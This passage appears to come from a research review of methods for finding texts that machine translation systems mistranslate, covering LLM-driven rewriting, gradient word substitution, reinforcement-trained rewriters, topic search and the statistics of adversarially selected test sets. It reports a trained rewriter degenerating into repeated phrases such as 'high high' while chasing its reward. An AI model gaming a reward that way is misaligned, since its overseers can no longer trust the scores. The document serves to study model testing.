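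The last five rounds show that the judge's scores are noisy. The LLM stopped changing the sentence after round 6, and the Czech translation was also identical in rounds 6 and 8, yet the judge gave it 70 the first time and 62 the second. The lowest of 11 such scores will tend to be low partly by chance. If the scores for a text varied at random with a standard deviation of 4 points, and no rewrite made it any harder, the lowest of 11 would still be about 6 points below the average. Some of the fall in MT-breaker's scores must come from picking the lowest score.

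A German run from the same seed ended in stranger English, with "coffin corner practice drills to nail it on the checkride exam...not!" Along the way it did expose a useful error, when the system translated "checkride", a flying test, as *Prüfungsfahrt*, which suggests a driving test. Zouhar and colleagues mark round 5 of this run as having the lowest average, but their printed scores average 79.5 for round 5 and 70.5 for round 9, so either the mark or a score is wrong.

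### What the program copied and what it left out

Zouhar and colleagues followed the practitioners in modifying one input repeatedly and set a limit of ten rounds because that was the longest any practitioner persisted. Their method also starts from existing text, as all seven practitioners did at some point.

They left out malformed input because quality estimation may misjudge it and because they wanted a fair comparison with other methods. The LLM didn't always keep to grammatical edits. For example, it turned the seed "Heheh not one but three!" into "Heheh not one, two, but three!!!11!oneeleven".

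The program differs from the practitioners in other ways that Zouhar and colleagues discuss less. Most of the practitioners began with text they expected to be hard, whereas the program's seeds were a random sample. MT-breaker also never abandons a seed early, so even a hopeless one gets ten rounds. A practitioner decides whether an output is wrong before choosing the next input. In MT-breaker, no person reads the translations during the search, so the LLM has to detect the errors, and the program uses an automatic score to make the final choice.

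### Results on 100 seeds

The seeds were 100 English texts from the WMT24 test set. The target languages were Czech, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Polish, and the systems were Google Translate, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3. For comparison, an LLM wrote hard texts in one attempt without seeing any translations. Since MT-breaker selects from many versions, Zouhar and colleagues also ran this one-shot method ten times for each text and kept the hardest result.

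| Texts | Quality, LLM judge | Quality, MetricX | Naturalness | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 89.8 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 247 |
| One-shot | 81.9 | 76.1 | 57.5 | 126 |
| One-shot, hardest of ten | 73.9 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 131 |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 67.5 | 76.8 | 82.7 | 262 |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 45.4 | 57.9 | 29.8 | 148 |

Lower quality means a harder text. Naturalness is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that a human wrote the text.

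The fairest test of repeated rewriting compares the seedless version with the hardest of ten one-shot texts, because both start without a seed text, make ten attempts and keep the worst-scoring one. The two quality scores average 73.4 for the one-shot texts and 51.6 for the seedless ones, so the feedback seems to have helped a great deal. It's unclear which part of the feedback helped, because the LLM saw its own earlier drafts as well as the translations. Testing a version that saw only the drafts would have shown whether the translations mattered.

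The seeded version has no such advantage. Its average score is 72.2, close to 73.4, and the two scorers differ on which texts were harder. Its rewrites were also longer than the seeds (40 words versus 33), which gives a system more chances to make mistakes. The seeds do provide variety and more natural English.

### Why showing the program its scores did not help

In another version, the LLM also saw the quality score of each translation. Unexpectedly, this made the final texts easier to translate. The LLM judge's average score rose from 67.5 to 69.2 for the seeded texts and from 45.4 to 60.0 for the seedless texts.

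Zouhar and colleagues explain this by the spread of the scores. In the seedless version, the average score per round was the same with and without this information, but the variance was 297 with it and 325 without. The program keeps only the worst result, so it gains from a wider spread. They suspect that the LLM used most of its rounds to extend whichever text had the lowest score, and that this was sometimes a dead end.

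The difference in variance looks too small to explain the result by itself, since the standard deviations are 17.2 and 18.0. The lowest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the wider spread should lower it by about 1.2 points. The gap between the two seedless versions, averaged over both scorers, is 11 points. But the reported variances may combine differences between texts with differences within a run, and only the latter affect how low a run can go. If the LLM kept producing near-copies of its current best text, the spread within a run would have shrunk much more than the overall standard deviation did.

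The dead-end explanation is plausible in any case, and it also applies to people. A tester who always builds on the sentence with the worst translation so far may keep changing a sentence that won't lead to any new failures.

### Do the texts defeat other systems and languages?

A text that MT-breaker writes against one system is usually also harder for the others, but to a lesser degree. When the seedless version targeted Google Translate, the final texts scored 45.1 on Google Translate and between 68.9 and 70.7 on the other three systems. The original seeds had scored between 85.6 and 89.9 on the four systems.

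Transfer between languages was similar. Seedless texts written against German lowered the German score by 33 points, from 92.5 to 59.4. Texts written against the other four languages lowered the German score by 18 to 21 points, or 54% to 63% as much. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that difficulty is mostly a property of the source text. These figures support that conclusion only weakly, since over a third of the effect depended on writing the texts against the language being tested.

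They also tried targeting all four systems at once by showing the LLM every translation and selecting the text with the lowest average score. They argue that this captures more general difficulty, because the texts were also harder for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that no run had targeted. The claim holds for the one-shot texts but not for MT-breaker's. Seedless texts written against all four systems scored 76.5 with o4-mini, while those written against a single system averaged 76.6.

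Each set of texts exploits one system's weaknesses, so Zouhar and colleagues warn against using it to rank other systems. They suggest running MT-breaker separately against each system and comparing the worst results.

### What professional translators and annotators found

All the scores so far come from programs, and one of those scores was also used to pick the final texts. As a check, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators translate the Czech and German texts written against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Professional annotators then gave each human and machine translation an overall score and marked individual errors. The table shows the overall scores for the texts that the translators translated, and the share that they left untranslated.

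| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human translators | Left untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 68.0 | 69.4 | 0.5% |
| One-shot, hardest of ten | 64.9 | 64.2 | 4.0% |
| MT-breaker, seeded | 65.3 | 67.2 | 1.5% |
| MT-breaker, seedless | 54.9 | 54.5 | 28.5% |

Human ratings support the seeded version less strongly than automatic ratings do. The LLM judge scored translations of the seeded texts 17.8 points lower than translations of the seeds, while the annotators scored them only 2.7 points lower. The error marks show a larger drop than the annotators' scores, at 7 points on a 100-point scale. Selecting for the lowest automatic score probably explains part of the difference between the human and automatic ratings.

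The seedless texts were hard for everyone, and some were barely translatable. The German translators left 53 of the 100 untranslated, while the Czech translators left only four. The two groups may have had different ideas about when to refuse.

People's overall scores on the seedless texts were no better than Gemini's. People did do better on the error marks, 89.2 to 81.1, so the texts were somewhat harder for the machine. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have learned what is hard from web pages about human translation, and therefore writes texts that are hard for people. Such texts are weak tests of a machine for the same reason that untranslatable puns are.

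### Replacing words by gradient

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) worked with Zouhar on another way to find hard text, described in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*. Their program looks for word changes that lower the score from Sentinel, the model that predicts translation quality from the source alone. It doesn't use ideas from an LLM or look at any translations.

Trying every change would take too long. A text with 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000 has about 200,000 possible single-word replacements. The program therefore estimates the effect of each one from Sentinel's gradient, which measures how the predicted quality *D* responds to small changes in the input. If *T* is a table with a 1 for each word in its position and 0 everywhere else, replacing word *u* at position *i* with word *v* changes the prediction by roughly

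$$\Delta D \approx \frac{\partial D}{\partial T_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial D}{\partial T_{i,u}}$$

One backward pass through the model gives these values for the whole vocabulary at every position. The program shortlists the 200 replacements with the largest gradients, samples 64 new versions of each current text, and scores them directly. The score combines Sentinel's prediction with a penalty for bad grammar and another for differing too much from the other candidates. About 50 versions go on to the next step, including some chosen at random so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.

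The simpler form of the program swaps only whole words. The other form also uses word fragments. To restore fluency, it then runs a second phase that lowers the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

One seed was "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase turned this into "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today". The second phase ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." This final sentence is fluent, but it has lost the original meaning and doesn't look hard to translate. Sentinel still gave it a difficulty of 71%, compared with 53% for the seed.

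Kalikman and colleagues tested 200 seeds with three systems and five target languages. The quality column in the table gives the xCOMET score, an automatic score from 0 to 1. The other columns give human ratings from 1 to 5 for 25 of the texts, which an older system, NLLB, translated.

| Texts | xCOMET | Grammar | Plausibility | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
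| Paraphrases | 0.88 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| An LLM replaces two words | 0.86 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Gradient, whole words | 0.86 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Gradient, two phases | 0.82 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Two random common words | 0.75 | not rated | not rated | not rated |

The main result is that the gradient search lowered xCOMET from 0.93 to 0.82. Swapping in two common words at random lowered it further for every language and system in the detailed results, which makes the main result much less impressive. The value for random words in the last row is the average for the same three systems. The two methods were closer on MetricX.

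The case for the gradient search therefore depends on the quality of its English, which people rated poorly. The two-phase texts had slightly lower perplexity than the seeds, but people rated their grammar at 2.4, compared with 4.0 for the seeds. People also rated their translations lower, at 3.4 compared with 3.8, but with only 25 texts the margins of error overlap.

### Training a model to do the rewriting

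Optimizing against Sentinel has another risk, which shows up in a later experiment. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, to make a text harder in a single rewrite. During training, the model writes several versions of each text and receives a reward for each. Versions that earn more than the others from the same text become more likely in future. Most of the reward depends on how far the rewrite *y* lowers an automatic quality score compared with the original *x*:

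$$r = \mathrm{clip}\bigl(5\,(\mathrm{QE}(x) - \mathrm{QE}(y)),\ -2,\ 2\bigr)$$

If the score falls from 0.63 to 0.48, this part of the reward is 0.75. The model also earns rewards for good grammar and for keeping roughly the same length and meaning.

When Sentinel supplied the quality score, the trained model wrote texts that Sentinel rated very hard, but the translation systems handled them slightly better than the originals (COMET 0.66 versus 0.63). When the score came from actual translations, COMET fell to 0.48. The same LLM without training produced rewrites that scored 0.64, although it was clearly instructed to make the text harder. Feedback from real translations evidently matters, as it does for a person searching by hand. The two translation systems, NLLB and a Helsinki model, are weak by current standards, so these results may not hold for the best systems.

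Too much training ruined the texts. At one stage, the phrases the model produced most often included "low key", "real deal" and "dead set". It had apparently learned to produce colloquialisms, which were the first inputs that three of the seven practitioners tried. After further training, the most common pair of words was "high high", which occurred 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues had to choose a version of the model from before this happened.

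### Searching topics instead of rewriting text

A program doesn't need to rewrite text if it can find hard text that already exists. The bandit search from the earlier discussion of stopping rules works this way. *Searching for Difficult-to-Translate Test Examples at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), another version of the same work, describes how the search obtains its texts.

An LLM first divides five broad subjects, such as business and law, into narrower and narrower topics (business, finance, corporate finance), about 3,200 in all. The program tests a topic with a passage of 20 to 40 words that an LLM has extracted from Google search results, and an LLM judge scores translations of the passage. The program tries a new topic 70% of the time and otherwise returns to the hardest one so far.

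The hardest topic, the difference between a prison and a jail, had an average difficulty of 39.5, where difficulty is 100 minus the quality score. Speech, the hardest category in WMT25, averaged 17.3 with much longer passages. This comparison makes the search look better than it should, because it sets the hardest of thousands of topics against the average of a whole category. The 25 hardest social media texts from WMT24 had an average difficulty of 39.9.

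Xu and colleagues estimate that a search costing $104 would find harder topics than random sampling at a cost of $10,403. The figures for the larger budgets come from simulations. They also acknowledge that a topic can look unusually hard because the judge scores it badly. Their examples suggest that many of the failures are real, though:

- A Czech translation used *věznice* for both "jails" and "prisons", so that a passage explaining the difference contrasted prisons with prisons.
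- In a Chinese passage on the law of battery, meaning unlawful physical contact, the word became 电池, the kind of battery that powers a torch.
- A German passage about the removal of a case to a federal court called it *Abschiebung*, "deportation".

The five hardest topics that Xu and colleagues list all concern law. None of the opening inputs recorded in the practitioner interviews was a legal text, so a program may have found a weakness that people working from the usual list of hard inputs would have missed.

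### Are the texts too unnatural to be useful?

The Last Translation Benchmark, whose first author, Zouhar, also led the work on MT-breaker, criticizes these programs. It objects that methods for finding or generating hard examples often produce unnatural inputs, which don't reflect real uses of translation and give little insight into why authentic text is difficult.

It is fair to criticize the gradient search and the seedless texts as unnatural, and the German translators left more than half of the seedless texts untranslated. The criticism is weaker for seeded MT-breaker, whose texts an LLM rated 82.7 for naturalness, though that rating may be generous. In one case, a video transcript about cooking instant grits on a camping stove was rewritten to include "Fire, no cap. Let's get this bread. It's bussin'." Each phrase is real slang, but few campers would use all of them when talking about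 grits.

Zouhar and colleagues reply in the MT-breaker paper that the texts are unusual on purpose, since ordinary text is rarely difficult enough to expose a system's worst performance. This is a good answer to the complaint that the texts aren't typical, because hand-written tests aren't typical either, but it doesn't justify using texts that nobody would ever write.

Zogaj and colleagues found that their rewrites contained fewer grammatical errors than the originals, 1.4 per text instead of 3.5, so bad grammar can't explain the worse translations. Human raters did find the rewrites moderately less natural than the originals, while an LLM judged them more natural. That disagreement is a reason to be cautious about relying on an LLM to certify that generated text sounds human. The topic search largely avoids unnatural text by using text from real web pages.

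The complaint about causes is harder to answer, because a list of the worst-scoring texts doesn't explain what went wrong, and MT-breaker returns only one version from each run. Its record of the other versions could be more useful, since neighbouring rounds often differ by a word or two, but even these pairs need careful reading. Between rounds 3 and 4 of the Czech run, only the end of the English sentence changed, from "attitudes" to "attitude recoveries", and the average score rose by 18 points. But the Czech for "stalls and spins" also changed, although the English had not. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that "attitudes" had caused the problem.

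The legal examples are much easier to interpret, because several texts on one topic fail over the same term. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that the phrases the trained model uses most often could also point to a cause, but they did not investigate this. In both cases, a person still has to read the failures and work out what they have in common.

### People and programs with equal effort

None of the four papers on these programs compares what a human tester and a program find when given the same time, money or number of inputs. The Last Translation Benchmark doesn't either, although Zouhar and colleagues argue that contributors can draw on their experience of languages and cultures to find failures that "automatic methods would not find or generate". The AdaTest and shopping assistant studies come closest, but they compared people working alone with people who had help from an LLM.

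The result of a direct comparison between a person and a program would depend heavily on how equal effort is defined. With 100 seeds, five languages, four systems and 11 versions of each text, one variant of MT-breaker needs about 22,000 translations. At the pace of the students who tested the shopping assistant without help, one person would need more than 1,250 hours to try as many. If both had the same number of inputs, the person could spend minutes thinking about each one, but if both had the same number of hours, the program could try thousands of times as many.

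A useful comparison would count distinct failures that human readers consider serious, in texts that a professional can translate well. Quality estimation would be a poor measure because MT-breaker uses it to choose its final texts.

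## What a set of hand-found failures does and does not show

Searching by hand produces a list of inputs on which a system failed. People use such lists to conclude that the system has a particular weakness, that it is worse than another system, or that it will often fail its users. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and a list that firmly supports the first may be no evidence for the other two.

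### From one failure to a weakness

Because a system's output can vary between runs, a single failure may be due to chance. Suppose a system mistranslates each of 20 hard sentences on 30% of runs, at random. A tester who tries each sentence once will see about six failures and may conclude that the system has six weaknesses. On a second run, the system will probably get about four of those six right, because they were no harder for it than the other 14.

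*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 academic questions that experts had written to defeat leading LLMs. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model in the screening got it wrong. When the researchers tested the same models on the finished exam, GPT-4o still answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 8.0%. They attributed this to noise in the models' output. The screening rules may also explain some of the correct answers, because multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the exam, could qualify even if one model had answered correctly.

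An error that recurs on every run may still be peculiar to one sentence, so the tester also needs variants. Suppose a system mistranslates 5% of sentences for unrelated reasons. Five new sentences that share only the suspected cause would all fail by coincidence about once in three million times (0.05 to the power of 5). Five failures are therefore strong evidence for that cause, provided the sentences differ in everything else. Five sentences about male nurses, for example, also share the word "nurse", which could itself be causing the errors.

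The fault may also be in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and someone collecting failures will keep that question. Suppose 2% of newly written questions have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 questions, the searcher keeps nearly all of the 20 with a wrong key but only 196 of the 980 with a correct one. Questions with a wrong key then make up about 9% of the collection.

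The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did not expect reviewers to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Scale AI, which ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 after readers sent in corrections and the organisers removed questions that a web search could answer. Even so, a final audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For a sample in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, since some reviewers had missed a relevant paper that another knew. But the rate is high enough that a developer should check a failure with a second expert before trying to fix it.

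### Why the targeted system looks worse

Suppose two translation systems, A and B, each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 sentences, and that 40 of the failures are on sentences that defeat both. The systems are equally good, but their scores depend on which sentences end up in the test:

| Sentences in the test | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those that A fails | 100 | 0% | 60% |
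| Those that B fails | 100 | 60% | 0% |
| Those that at least one fails | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

A tester who searches only for sentences that A fails on, and then runs both systems on those sentences, will report that B is 60 points better. This false advantage shrinks as the systems' weaknesses overlap more. B would lead by 90 points if the two shared only the ten failures expected by chance, and would have no lead if they failed on exactly the same sentences.

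When a test is built from one system's failures, that system can score below a much worse one. If system A fails on 100 of 1,000 sentences and system B fails on 200, including 60 of A's 100, then A fails half as often overall. But on a test made up of A's 100 failures, B would score 40% and A would score 0%.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran an experiment in which this effect is easy to see. They paid crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and assigned them at random to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and one worked without a model. The table shows how often BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer:

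| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| Written to fool BERT, random selection | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The two models scored almost the same until the researchers kept only the questions that had fooled BERT. This selection guaranteed that BERT would score zero for exact answers, so RoBERTa appeared to be seven points better. RoBERTa had no lead on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, where BERT scored 17.1 and RoBERTa 16.7. RoBERTa's low scores show that the models shared most of their weaknesses. If its failures had been unrelated to BERT's, it would have answered nearly 30% of those questions exactly right, instead of about 7%.

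The second row casts some doubt on hand search. Crowdworkers who were trying to fool BERT wrote questions that were only about three points harder for it than questions from people who never saw a model. Almost all of the final set's difficulty came from discarding the questions that didn't fool it. These crowdworkers spent two or three minutes on five questions and earned a bonus of 15 cents per success, so practitioners with more time and knowledge may well do better.

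### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

The best-known early dataset of this type is Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Writers tried to fool a version of BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the next two. The researchers trained each round's model on the data collected up to that point.

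In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested a range of models on this dataset after training them only on ordinary examples. In the last two rounds, most models did about as well as random guessing, which is right a third of the time, but RoBERTa did markedly worse. A model that simply lacked the ability would score near chance, so RoBERTa's lower score is a sign that the writers had selected questions against it.

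Only a few human-written datasets of this kind existed, so Phang and colleagues also used a program that starts with an existing test set and discards the examples that are easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 models. When they tested a model on the examples left after filtering with that same model, it usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose.

Filtering with strong models also scrambled the ranking of the other models. On one test where most had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. With every score that close to guessing, a few lucky answers could move a model several places. The remaining examples were also the ones on which human labellers had agreed least, so the ranking depended on the most debatable items in the test.

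Dynabench, a 2021 platform, extended the Adversarial NLI method into a continuing process in which people write new examples to fool current models. This keeps a test from becoming too easy, but each new batch can still be unfair to the models it was meant to fool.

All of these models are obsolete, but selection still affects scores in the same way. At the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions and o1 scored 7.8%. Only o1 had been used to screen the questions, so the gap is no evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was better. Selection doesn't explain every low score, however, since Grok 2 wasn't used in the screening either and scored 3.2%.

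### Making the comparison fair

One remedy is to search each system separately, with equal effort, and compare the results. If the same testers spend an hour on each system, start from the same texts and work in a balanced order, the number of distinct serious failures they find per hour is a fair basis for comparison. Testers also have to judge both systems' output equally strictly, which is easier if they don't know which system they are testing.

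Another is to search against both systems at once and keep every sentence that either of them fails. In the last row of the table for A and B, the 840 missing sentences are ones that both systems translate correctly, so leaving them out removes the same number of correct answers from each. The scores fall, but the difference in the number of correct answers is the same as on the full 1,000 sentences, however good or bad the two systems are. In practice, testers find only some of the failures, so they still have to look equally hard for A's and B's.

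This protects only the systems in the search. A third system, C, might fail on 30 sentences that A and B both get right. None of those sentences would enter the test, so C would look better than it is. Adding more systems reduces the problem, but the search then takes more work. If the testers keep only sentences that every system fails, all the systems score zero and nobody can rank them. The Last Translation Benchmark comes close to this, since at least eight of the ten systems shown to a contributor have to fail.

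Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model to measure how hard the dataset is. MT-breaker's texts illustrate the second point, because they were usually hardest for the system the program had targeted.

### How often users will meet the failures

The chance that a system fails on an ordinary input depends on what share *w* of users' inputs each kind *k* makes up and how often the system fails on that kind (the rate *q*).

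$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_k w_k\, q_k$$

A hand search gives the tester some idea of *q* for the kinds of input they try, but it gives no information about *w*. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Nurses whom the context shows to be men | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users' sentences | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Failure rate on such sentences | 90% | 2% |
| Average number of tries to find a failure | 1.1 | 50 |
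| Failures per million sentences in use | 9 | 1,000 |

Users would meet the error with dates more than 100 times as often as the error with nurses, but the tester would find the error with nurses almost immediately. A tester who tries only ten dates has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of missing the problem with them. Hand search therefore tends to find failures that occur reliably on a narrow class of inputs and to miss occasional failures on common ones. Only someone who tests a random sample of real inputs can tell which matters more in practice.

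The worst case still deserves separate attention. A wrong time for an insulin dose could kill somebody even if only one user in a million sees it. Where people want the system to fail, *w* can also change quickly. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may be extremely rare until a red teamer posts it online, and then thousands of people may try it.

Humanity's Last Exam drew more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. This 19% isn't the models' error rate in ordinary use or on academic questions, because contributors were trying to write questions the models would fail, for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

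Phan and colleagues write that the exam's low scores at launch were likewise "partially by design", and the scores soon rose. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score, 48.4%, as of February 12, 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' results page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The firm has since added HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, according to its *AI Model Evaluations*. A score of 55.5% doesn't mean that a scientist who uses the model will get a wrong answer nearly half the time, just as o1's 8% didn't mean that it was almost always wrong.

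### Training on the failures

If hand-found failures resembled the inputs that users send, training a model on them ought to improve it generally. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by training models on either questions that had fooled BERT or an equal number of questions written without a model. On three earlier test sets that people had written to fool models, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on the ordinary ones.

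On nine of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly worse after training on questions written to defeat a model than after training on ordinary questions. The gap was more than ten points on six of the nine. One of the exceptions was DROP, whose questions people had also written to defeat a model.

In one set of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the matching set of ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers had little reason to ask about them, and a model trained on the questions that fooled BERT got few examples of this kind. Training on a random selection of the writers' questions, including those that BERT had answered correctly, generally worked better than training only on those that had fooled it.

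This result comes from a single round of data collection with models that are very weak by today's standards. Phang and colleagues cite work in which models trained over many successive rounds did better. A developer who finds a failure today should probably still mix examples of it with ordinary data and check that nothing else has got worse.

### Estimating what remains unfound

A tester with 100 recorded failures may want to know whether the search is nearly complete. The Good–Turing estimate gives a partial answer from the list alone. The tester sorts the failures into kinds and counts the kinds that have come up exactly once. If *f*₁ is that count and *n* is the total number of failures, then

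$$P(\text{the next failure is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 30 of the 100 failures a tester has found are the only ones of their kind, the next failure has roughly a 30% chance of being a new kind. If the tester had found the same 100 failures in a random order, the last one would have had a 30% chance of being one of those 30, and therefore of being a new kind when it was found. The next failure follows 100 others instead of 99, so its chance is about the same.

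Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, cites a proof that its mean squared error is less than 1/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. With 100 failures, the typical error is therefore below ten percentage points, so an estimate of 30% means roughly 20% to 40%.

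The estimate gives the chance that the next failure will be of an unseen kind, but not how many unseen kinds remain. A 30% chance could be spread over five kinds or 5,000, and some of them could be far more serious than anything on the list.

The estimated chance that the next example will be of a new type also depends on how finely the tester sorts the examples. In the Last Translation Benchmark, the rarest types of difficulty, such as onomatopoeia, have two examples each. Because no type has exactly one, the formula puts that chance at zero, which isn't credible. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their broad labels cover finer ones such as gender agreement. With narrower labels, some types would surely have had a single example.

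Hand search raises a deeper problem, because the formula assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same pool, and a tester who changes the input after every result breaks this assumption. Suppose the tester whose 100 failures include 30 one-off kinds writes one variant of each of those 30 that also makes the system fail. With 130 failures and no kind that occurs only once, the estimate drops from 30% to zero, though the tester hasn't explored anything new. A tester who moves on from each kind after finding it once would have 100 failures of 100 kinds and an estimate of 100%. In both cases, the estimate mostly reflects the tester's habits.

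Software engineers have the same difficulty with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. A blackbox fuzzer ignores its earlier results, while a greybox fuzzer uses them to choose new inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk that remains in a greybox search. The chance of finding a particular error rises as a greybox search progresses, so past results poorly predict the next discovery. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

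People who learn from each output have much the same problem, though the size of their error may differ. A tester can get closer to independent draws by choosing starting texts at random from a large collection and counting only the first failure from each. The tester can still use the variants for diagnosis but leaves them out of the count. The formula then estimates the chance that the next counted failure will be of a new kind, which the tester needs to know to decide whether to continue.
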